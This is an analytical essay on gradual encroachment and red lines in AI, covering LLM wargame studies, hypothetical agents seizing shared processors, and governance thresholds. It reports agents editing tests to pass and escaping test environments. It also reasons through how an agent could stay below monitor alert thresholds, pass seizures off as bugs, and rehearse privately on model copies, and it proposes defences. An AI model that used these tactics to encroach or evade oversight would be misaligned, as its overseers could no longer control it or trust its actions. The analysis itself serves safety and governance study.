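The challengers discussed so far have been governments, but AI systems may also compete for things they could take a little at a time. Researchers have mostly studied this by having language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, play state leaders in simulated crises. These tests show how a model plays a role that historians and strategists have written about at length. They do not settle what AI agents, programs that use such models to carry out long tasks with little supervision, would have reason to do if their own goals conflicted.

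### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more warheads and better technology, while the other had a much larger army.

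On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal was a statement of what the model intended to do, but the model could act differently. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from complete surrender through protests, sanctions, border incursions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Each action on the nuclear rungs had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally turning into a more violent one. Only the model that had made the move was told that the escalation was accidental.

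At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action to the highest level, and Gemini chose it once.

Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 percent of the 268 actions on the nuclear rungs. For the actual use of nuclear weapons, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another. Opponents de-escalated after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27 percent), about the same rate as for nuclear actions in general.

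No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which models chose 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules didn't reward concessions. The side on the higher rung gained territory, so a model that conceded while its opponent attacked would only have lost ground faster.

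### Reputation and deadlines

On the lower rungs of the ladder, where the stakes were low, Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. It went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time in the middle of the ladder and 60 percent of the time near the top. Its opponents could see its signals and actions for the previous five turns, but they did not adjust to the pattern. Claude won all six of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline.

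GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in those scenarios. It signaled restraint and then acted with restraint, and its rivals learned they could escalate safely. Claude wrote of GPT-5.2 that "repeated de-escalation undermines their deterrent threats." GPT-5.2 often saw that its rivals were exploiting its caution but did not change its play.

GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline. In one, whichever side held more territory after 15 turns would get all the mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it would have no later turn in which to recover, and won by using a tactical nuclear weapon. In another game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities with nuclear attack and won.

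The deadline may not account for the whole change, because Payne did not run the same scenarios with and without one. In some of the deadline scenarios, Payne also told the models that their country's survival was at stake. Still, GPT-5.2's rivals seem to have mistaken its past tolerance for a lack of any limit. Schelling saw the same mistake in the Soviet Union's conduct before the Cuban missile crisis.

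### What the scoring measured

The models mostly climbed the ladder through its intermediate rungs, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes jumped several rungs under a deadline. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for small steps, because the ladder measures how violent an action is, not how much it gains. For example, a landing on an empty island involves little violence but may gain the island permanently, while a nuclear test in the atmosphere is far more alarming but gains no land.

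Under Payne's rule for territory, the side that chose the higher rung each turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons, and a lead of 5 points won the game. A country that tested a nuclear bomb would therefore gain territory from one that had launched a full-scale conventional assault. The models could not choose to seize a particular piece of territory and stop there. A model could gain a little by going slightly higher than its opponent, but the size of the gain depended on the opponent's choice, which it could not see.

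Because both sides moved simultaneously, neither ever had to decide how to answer a completed move while the other waited, so the games also lacked the decision that defines a fait accompli. A side that lost territory could easily win it back by escalating further on the next turn, and the lead changed hands in 17 of the 21 games.

The game GPT-5.2 played against itself came closest to slow encroachment. It lasted the full 40 turns, neither side went beyond signaling that it might use nuclear weapons, and one side slowly lost territory throughout. But the final balance was only 0.48 points, less than a tenth of what a win required, and the gains came from small differences in intensity rather than from either side deciding to take a little land.

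### Other models in other crises

Most of the other experiments share these limits. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight simulated nations chose up to three actions a day for 14 days, and all of them saw each day's results the next day. The models often escalated suddenly and unpredictably.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the version of this game that began without a crisis to test whether simple changes would reduce escalation. They ran one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times in each condition. Cutting the model's randomness from its usual level to almost none lowered the average escalation score by 48 percent, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to write down ideas for de-escalation before it acted lowered the score by 57 percent,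 to 2.76. A more general instruction to weigh its aims against the risks lowered it by 28 percent.

So at least some of the violence in these games depends on how the researchers set up the model. It is unclear whether the calmer nations gained less or gained as much by quieter means, because the study did not measure whether nations achieved their aims.

The language a model reasons in can also matter a great deal. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the final turn of a ten-round contest over a fictional resource. Each model advised a country that could destroy its rival with nuclear weapons without facing retaliation. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds in versions where the country was losing, level or far ahead, and ran each version 30 times in each of four languages.

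Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones when the two sides were level. When its country was far ahead, the rates were 40 percent and zero. A separate test showed that the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt in which its country was far ahead, Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched most of the time in every language.

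Those five usually chose the largest step available, even when they were already winning. This was the last round and launching carried no risk, so their choices don't show a general dislike of small steps. A challenger goes slowly to avoid a reaction and to leave room for further gains, and neither reason applied here. In the version where the country was far ahead, it had built its lead 5 or 10 percentage points at a time, but Touchent had written those moves.

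Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, removed intermediate steps altogether. Two copies of a model chose in each round either to attack or to do nothing, and any attack ended the game. Attacking an opponent that did nothing was the best outcome, but mutual peace was better than mutual attack. Chupilkin ran 20 games with each of four models under four sets of rules:

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
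|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 43% |

Under the basic rules, almost all the wars began in the first round. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, peace always broke down, usually early. Their notes contained the same backward reasoning that Selten applied to his chain of stores, and they acted on it, although Selten had said he would not.

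### Threatening or using force

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving models a choice between demanding and taking. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how alarming the situation sounded, then put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack.

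| Model | No escalation | Threat of conventional force | Use of conventional force | Nuclear threat or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 28% | 17% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38% | 27% | 15% | 20% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 55% | 15% | 21% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 19% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 32% | 28% | 16% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36% | 29% | 19% | 15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40% | 25% | 26% | 10% |
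| Qwen3 | 45% | 21% | 18% | 16% |

Five of the eight models recommended threatening conventional force more often than using it. States, by contrast, have gained territory mostly by seizing it, but the comparison is weak. In the example that Jensen and colleagues print in full, an enemy has destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal during a war. The threat is meant to stop further attacks, and the use of force is a major offensive, so neither option resembles demanding or seizing an unguarded island.

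The answers were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time, and on 24 percent of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. It would therefore be hard to infer a model's general attitude to small steps from a few games in one setting.

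In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models, including DeepSeek V3.2, play out the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. The roles were the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 1.9 percent of the games the researchers counted as clean, and only three of the models ever did so. All eight became more aggressive when the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility.

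The low rate suggests that models playing the United States, like real states, found it hard to gain territory by agreement. It does not show that they would have preferred to take it piece by piece. Each game also lasted only about five rounds, which left little time for small gains to add up.

None of these experiments tested whether a model would take a small thing without asking, watch the reaction and then take another. They show that models can build a reputation and exploit an opponent's restraint, which salami tactics would require. They also show that time limits, wording and the language a model reasons in can change its play so much that its choices in a simulated crisis are a poor guide to what it would do elsewhere.

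### Why an agent might take things gradually

Suppose two companies share a pool of processors, and each has an AI agent that schedules its work. One agent starts running jobs on a processor allotted to the other company, without asking. The other agent, or the people it works for, can let this pass or respond. An agent could also take storage space or control of a shared file this way. It could take any of these alone, as a state can take an island, but it would need the other side's cooperation to get a signature or an approval.

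Researchers have not tested whether agents in this position prefer small steps. The arguments that they would are mostly inferred from the theory about states, though the simulations provide evidence on a few points.

Patience makes small steps more attractive. Suppose an agent can try to take 100 units at once, with an even chance of getting them all or losing 40, for an average gain of 30. Or it can take 10 units a day for ten days, with a 5 percent chance each day that someone stops it, in which case it keeps what it has already taken. If the agent values later gains as much as immediate ones, the slow approach is worth about 76 on average. If it values each day's gain at only 60 percent of the previous day's, the slow approach is worth about 22, and it should try for everything at once.

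Many agents have deadlines, and companies often replace a model within months, so an agent may not be more patient than a government, even though it does not get bored or face an election. An agent that expected its operator to replace it next week would gain little from a campaign that would not succeed until next year, unless it cared what its successor would have. The simulations also suggest that time limits lead to large moves. GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when it had a deadline, and Chupilkin's models always went to war when they knew how many rounds remained.

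Probing takes an AI agent very little time or effort. A navy may need weeks to test how a rival will react to a patrol, while a program can make a small request and read the reply in a second. This speed favors small steps. Suppose a defender will tolerate the loss of up to 60 units out of 100, and the challenger does not know the limit. The challenger can find it in seven tries by repeatedly splitting the remaining range in half, trying 50, then 75, then 62 and so on. But three of those tries exceed the limit, one of them by 15 units. If the challenger starts at 1 and adds one unit at a time, it needs 61 tries but exceeds the limit only once, by a single unit. The extra tries would be a serious burden for a navy, but a program could make them in about a minute.

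An agent might even probe in private. If the defender runs on a model that anyone can download or rent, the agent could test thousands of possible moves on a copy before making a real one, leaving the defender no incident to notice. No state has ever been able to rehearse this way against a rival government. However, the copy would lack the defender's instructions and memory, and Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that even the same model with the same instructions may respond differently the next time.

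There is better evidence that models learn from an opponent's behavior. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2's rivals recognized its restraint and exploited it, but what they had learned later misled them. An agent that infers an opponent's limit from past tolerance can be wrong, as governments have been, and it may make the mistake sooner.

Agents could also pass off deliberate steps as errors. Software often malfunctions, so borrowing a processor without permission might well be a bug. Schelling described the same excuse for probes. But in Payne's games, no model ever told an opponent that a move had been unintended, although accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games and the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Claude noted that an accident "may actually provide cover" for a later deliberate threat, because its opponent might take both as parts of one plan. Opponents did tend to read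 accidents as aggression.

So the models let accidents look deliberate, which may be useful in a nuclear crisis because it makes them seem dangerous. A challenger using small steps would want to pass off deliberate moves as accidents. For example, an agent that hoped to keep a borrowed processor would have more reason to seem harmless.

### Why small steps might fail

States let small losses pass mainly because resisting would do them more harm than the loss, as in the ten-slice example. Between software agents, resisting could do the defender very little harm. If an owner loses only 0.1 by having a monitoring program return a processor, it should take back every one, whether or not it expects another attempt, so it no longer has to guess the challenger's intentions. This inference comes from the same model that explains why states give way, and it is probably the best reason to expect agents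 to behave differently.

This assumes that the monitor notices. A system that checks every action will raise false alarms. If agents take 10,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor flags 1 percent of them, people have 100 alerts to review. If they have time for only 20, they will probably set the monitor to ignore the least serious ones. Anyone whose actions stay below the new threshold can then proceed without triggering an alert.

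Complete records make it much harder over time for an agent to pass off its gains as errors. Honest mistakes about whose processor is whose should sometimes favor one side and sometimes the other. If each mistake is equally likely to favor either side, the chance that 20 in a row will all favor the same agent is about one in 500,000. A log of 20 such errors can therefore be nearly conclusive, even though a single one proves very little. A full log also lets a defender add up its losses automatically instead of judging each one alone.

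A record helps only if the defender uses it. Claude's opponents in Payne's tournament had a record of its broken signals and still failed to anticipate the next one. It may be safer to have an ordinary program do the counting than to rely on a model to notice a pattern. The two sides also need a log that neither can edit.

The third obstacle for a challenger would be a verifiable promise that the defender will respond. States find it hard to make such promises because they can change their minds later. A company could instead install a short program that reverses any unauthorized use of its processors, and let the other company's agent inspect the code. If the agent could confirm that the program was running and that nobody could secretly switch it off, it would know in advance that small seizures would gain nothing.

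A language model's promise would be much less convincing, because nobody can predict its decisions from its weights the way a programmer can predict what a short program will do by reading it. If a model recommends force in one run and restraint in the next, its promise gives little assurance about what it will do later.

Automatic responses also have to allow for real accidents. If each of 20 moves has a 5 percent chance of going wrong, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. An accidental trigger is harmless if the response is to give a processor back, but it would be disastrous if the response were to shut down the other company's work, and worse still if it involved weapons.

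These protections are easiest to provide when a single operator runs all the agents, keeps the logs and can stop any of them. Agents working for rival companies or governments may have separate logs, secret code and no higher authority that can reverse a seizure. The arguments for small steps are stronger in that case because it is closer to the situation of states.

### Working around a restriction

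In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had sometimes worked around restrictions. Programmers have seen simple versions of this, such as a coding agent that edits the tests when it cannot make a program pass them.

Such conduct is a reason to take seriously the possibility that agents will act without permission, but it is not evidence of a strategy against a rival. An agent that gets around an obstacle during a task may have no view about who would object or whether they would let it go. A fait accompli requires a bet on how the other side will react, and salami tactics also require some intention to repeat the move. A series of workarounds would be evidence of salami tactics only if the agent kept them small to avoid a response, or went further because an earlier one had gone unpunished.

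Training might still produce gradual encroachment without any agent planning it. Suppose developers reward a model for finishing tasks and penalize it for every violation they notice. Over many rounds, training will tend to remove the violations they notice and leave the unnoticed ones that help finish the task. The model could end up committing violations just small enough that nobody reacts, without ever having reasoned about where that threshold lies. This too is inference, and isolated workarounds do not show that it has happened. It would still matter to a defender, because the losses would add up even if nobody intended them.

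### An experiment that offers the choice

An experiment could settle much of this by letting one agent, the challenger, move first and another, the defender, respond. The defender would start with 100 processors that would help both agents do their work. In each round the challenger could do nothing, ask for any number of processors, threaten to take them if the defender refused, or simply take them. The defender would see what had happened and could accept it, take the processors back at some loss to itself, or end the sharing arrangement at a heavy loss to both. The challenger would keep anything it took until the defender acted.

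Researchers would first need to distinguish a preference for small steps from ordinary calculation. They could do this by having two simple programs play the defender and announcing each program's rule in advance. The first would end the arrangement once its total losses passed 30, however fast they came, so the best reply is to take 30 at once and stop. The second would end it after any single loss above 10, whatever the total, so the best reply is to take 10 in every round. A challenger that took 10 at a time only from the second defender would be following its incentives, while one that did so with both would have a habit of going slowly.

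Models would then replace the programs as defenders, and the researchers could change one condition at a time. They could test the arguments about patience and error by stating or concealing the number of rounds and by replacing one move in 20 with a random one. They could test the opposing arguments by giving the defender either a complete log or only a vague memory, and by letting it install an automatic reversal that the challenger could inspect in some trials but not in others. If small seizures continued when the challenger could verify that it would lose everything it took, the argument about commitments would be wrong.

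Researchers should also run the same games with the processors renamed as islands and the agents as governments. If models took islands in small steps but did not do so with processors, they would probably be imitating accounts of states in their training data. This comparison would connect the two kinds of evidence, which existing studies treat separately.

The experiment would need far more games than a tournament of 21. Researchers would need about 400 games under each set of rules to detect reliably whether a change in the rules raises the share of challengers that take small steps from 50 to 60 percent. They would also have to repeat the games with new models. Since a model may recognize an artificial contest and play it as a game, some trials should place the same choice inside an ordinary task, where an extra processor would help the agent finish sooner.

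## Red lines for AI developers and AI agents

Governments and AI companies have already drawn lines without waiting for such experiments. European law sets a numerical threshold for large models, the leading developers have written thresholds for their own, and some researchers want states to threaten one another's most dangerous AI projects. Most of these lines restrict something that grows gradually, such as computing power or a model's skill. They can therefore be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable, which are the weaknesses Altman identified, and a line that applies to each step may not limit the total.

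### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The authors called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They worry that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, might build weapons its rivals could not counter, or that a state might lose control of it and endanger everyone. They argue that rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait for either outcome.

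The clearest example of what *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. The paper describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Spies would check for breaches at first, and inspectors might visit data centers later. A state that detected a breach would escalate from covertly spoiling a training run to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. The earlier steps deter by denial, since they make the project fail, while the last deters by punishment.

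In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. They call this a "salami slicing problem." If the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, China has no obvious point at which to act. China also may not know how far the United States has got, because a developer can hide or disperse its data centers and outsiders have trouble judging what a model could do in a war.

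*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the same problem. Each new model speeds up human researchers a little more than the last, so a rival would struggle to show that any particular one had crossed the line. Moving the line back to models merely capable of automated research does not help much. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also make it better at AI research, and a model's abilities can grow after training as people give it better tools. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but the threatening state can't tell whether anyone has crossed the line until the inspectors arrive.

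The threat of sabotage may be weak in any case. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. A developer whose training run is corrupted can also restart from a saved copy. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that sabotage would slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. It warns that if projects became hard to hack, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat.

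### Does the reply deal with gradual progress?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered that the proposal does contain a usable red line, the recursion itself. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines in advance, because states can start with ambiguous ones, keep talking about what they would not accept, and use minor sabotage to show that a rival has gone too far.

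A red line at full automation is fairly precise but incomplete. Suppose AI systems do their share of the research 100 times as fast as people would, while people do the rest at the usual pace and neither can get ahead of the other.

| Share of the research done by AI | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 91% | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

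Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. In this example, a project reaches that speed while people still do 9 percent of the work. If it kept people for only the last 1 percent, perhaps to approve each experiment, it could reach a fiftyfold speedup, and its government could still truthfully deny that the research was fully autonomous. The last few percentage points of automation bring the biggest jumps in speed, so a rival would be more likely to notice the change by watching the pace of progress than by watching whether people were still involved.

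Hendrycks and Khoja's case for ambiguity has a similar gap. They point out that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Even if the threat prevented a blackout, it did not keep hackers out. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure operators' systems for at least five years.

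The ladder is their best answer to gradual progress, because a small act of sabotage is a believable reply to a small advance and a missile strike is not. But low-level sabotage can become routine, as it did in the tabletop exercises. The saboteur can also use small steps, with each intrusion going a little deeper than the last. The two sides would probably disagree about who was changing the status quo. Wildeford and Delaney note that training a large model is normal today and attacking a data center is not. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and they expect norms to change accordingly.

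Critics who agree that progress will be gradual draw opposite conclusions from it. MIRI wants much earlier red lines, on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place, which foreign governments could monitor more easily, though it accepts that these would delay some of AI's benefits. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps," unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would give one state control over the others. He therefore prefers promises not to attack, along with stronger defenses against AI-related harm. But many small advantages can add up to a decisive one, so someone would still have to track their combined effect to meet Mazarr's own goal of keeping the United States from falling decisively behind.

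Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a recursion might come too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, and say that inspections could then support earlier lines. Earlier lines would help address gradual progress, but they would depend on inspections that states have not agreed to. As it stands, the proposal is better suited to a sudden dash for superintelligence than to steady progress toward it.

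### "Joint guardrails"

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less than any of these proposals would require. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were required, but gave no details. China's official account had one line on the subject, which included keeping AI "always under human control." At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

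Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account, but even its scope is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Thorbecke quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions," which leaves out minor ones. Being "involved" could also mean only that an officer approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds. None of these accounts explains who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. For now the guardrails are a subject for negotiation rather than a red line, though a working channel would at least give the two sides a place to negotiate one.

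### The European compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act sets a much more exact line, based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The Act allows such a model, but its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers estimate the compute themselves. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules.

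For the original developer, this is a fairly good cumulative threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat any work the developer does after the main training run as part of the same model, even after release. A developer therefore can't stay under the limit by dividing the training into many small sessions.

The threshold still leaves some gaps. Estimates may be off by 30 percent, so a developer that reports 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵. Distillation, in which a small model is trained using a large one, leaves a larger gap because the small model's total need not include the compute used to train the large one. A company could therefore train a very large model, keep it off the market, and sell a smaller one with much of the large model's capability. The Commission can designate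 a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, as its *General FAQ* explains.

A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines leave open whether successive modifications by the same company add up. It notes that the Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere, which is a reason to do the same here. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

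Suppose the original training used 90 units of compute, so that the limit for a modification is 30. A company that makes three modifications of 25 units each has used 75 in total, but it has no new duties if each modification counts separately. If the limit were also recalculated from the latest version's total compute each time, three modifications of just under a third each would bring the total to almost 2.4 times the original. Even a rule that added up one company's modifications would not cover a series in which a different company made each one.

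According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), earlier drafts of the guidelines also applied the one-third rule to the original developer, so a large enough change would have created a new model. The final version appears to have dropped this. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and they can apparently keep improving those models without losing the extra time, provided they do not start a new large training run.

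Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Technology's Legal Edge notes that few current modifications are likely to reach the one-third mark. Yet a little extra training can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The Commission can still judge a modification significant on other grounds, but the line then loses the precision that made a numerical threshold attractive.

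A fixed limit also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the limit dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it, but that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the limit would exempt ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the capable ones, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²³ in 2026.

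The Act's test of ability has no fixed baseline. A provider whose model exceeds the compute limit can seek an exemption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and according to the guidelines, that standard is expected to rise over time. If all developers advance together, a model that would have caused alarm in 2024 can count as ordinary two years later.

### Agents that left their test environments

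In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act does not cover such testing because of an exemption for research.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market." If the lawyers are right, a company could give an unreleased agent a little more access to the outside world in each test, and the provisions on systemic risk would not apply until the model went on sale, even though an agent can do harm well before then.

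The Commission could draw some replies from its own guidelines. They date a model's life from the start of its main training run, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. They also treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including uses that affect people's rights. Breaking into someone's computer could well affect those rights, although it is uncertain whether a court would accept that a test was an internal use of this kind. The exemption covers only the period before release, so it would be a weaker defense for a model already on sale. Whether there is a gap may therefore depend on which models escaped.

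Nothing in this dispute shows that either company, or any agent, deliberately exploited the exemption. It exists to let researchers experiment without first meeting every rule for a commercial product. Removing it altogether would burden many harmless experiments, but a narrower rule could end the exemption only for tests in which an agent can reach systems outside the laboratory.

### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

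The leading developers also publish their own thresholds, usually in terms of what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI set two levels, "High" and "Critical," for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the weapons category, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. In self-improvement, it reaches High if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. The framework requires safeguards before the release of a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

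One sign of Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. A company can't stay below this threshold by keeping a few people involved, as it could if the line were set at full automation. Because the baseline is fixed at 2024, many small improvements also count toward the same total.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* guarded against small steps differently. For much of 2025, it required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last fully assessed model, or when six months of improvements had accumulated. Both triggers reset after each assessment, but this did little harm because each assessment still compared the model with the same capability thresholds.

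The weak point is that a company decides whether its own model has crossed the line, and it loses money if the answer is yes. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model had reached that point. They may well have been right, but an outsider could not easily check. Anthropic has also erred on the side of caution, applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model needed them.

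A developer can approach a red line by releasing a series of models that each fall just below a threshold, and the same developer can move the line by rewriting the threshold. Between states, these choices usually belong to different parties, since the challenger advances and the defender decides whether to give ground. The public bears much of the risk but has no vote on either the releases or the threshold.

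Developers made several such changes in 2025 and 2026, not all of which loosened the rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks, choosing to handle it through its usage rules instead. It also wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it did, it promised to announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered employees with lasting access to the systems that handle its models.

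The largest change came in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral promise to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. It argued that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that some of the safeguards for very capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

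These reasons are serious, because a line that nobody can measure does little good and a promise that a company would be unwilling to keep is a poor basis for planning. But the same reasons could justify further loosening whenever competition intensifies. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, told TIME that he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger increases slowly and no single moment causes alarm.

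Publishing a revision makes it easier to criticize. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to explain any material change within 30 days. The law does not stop developers from moving their red lines, and readers who compare each version only with the previous one may miss how far the lines have moved. Comparing the latest version with the first would show the total change.

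### Designing lines for gradual progress

The most direct remedy for small steps is to limit their total. For modified models, regulators could add up all the compute anyone had used on a model since its original release. But a small company that wanted to adapt a model would then need to know what every earlier company had done to it, and might inherit duties because of someone else's work. Keeping a separate total for each company would be easier to administer, but successive companies could then each stay under the limit while their combined changes exceeded it.

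A fixed starting point stops the standard from drifting, but as AI does more of OpenAI's research, its staff will find it harder to estimate how fast they would have worked with the tools of 2024. The company could keep records of how long standard projects took that year, or repeat a few of them without AI. Either would be slow, and no comparison with 2024 will be exact.

Outside measurement would make both kinds of limit more believable. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify limits on how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. This is still uncommon. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, in which developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 percent. She also reports that Tencent has become the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent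 evaluations of the most serious risks. But auditors need access to a company's secrets, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that an AI inspector could examine code on site and report only whether it complied, but both sides would have to trust the inspector.

The response to a breach also has to be mild enough that someone will use it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how the US government made two of the most capable American models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. If officials can only shut a model down or do nothing, they will usually let a minor breach pass. A graduated rule might require extra tests at half the limit, an outside evaluation at three-quarters, and a halt to further training only at the limit itself.

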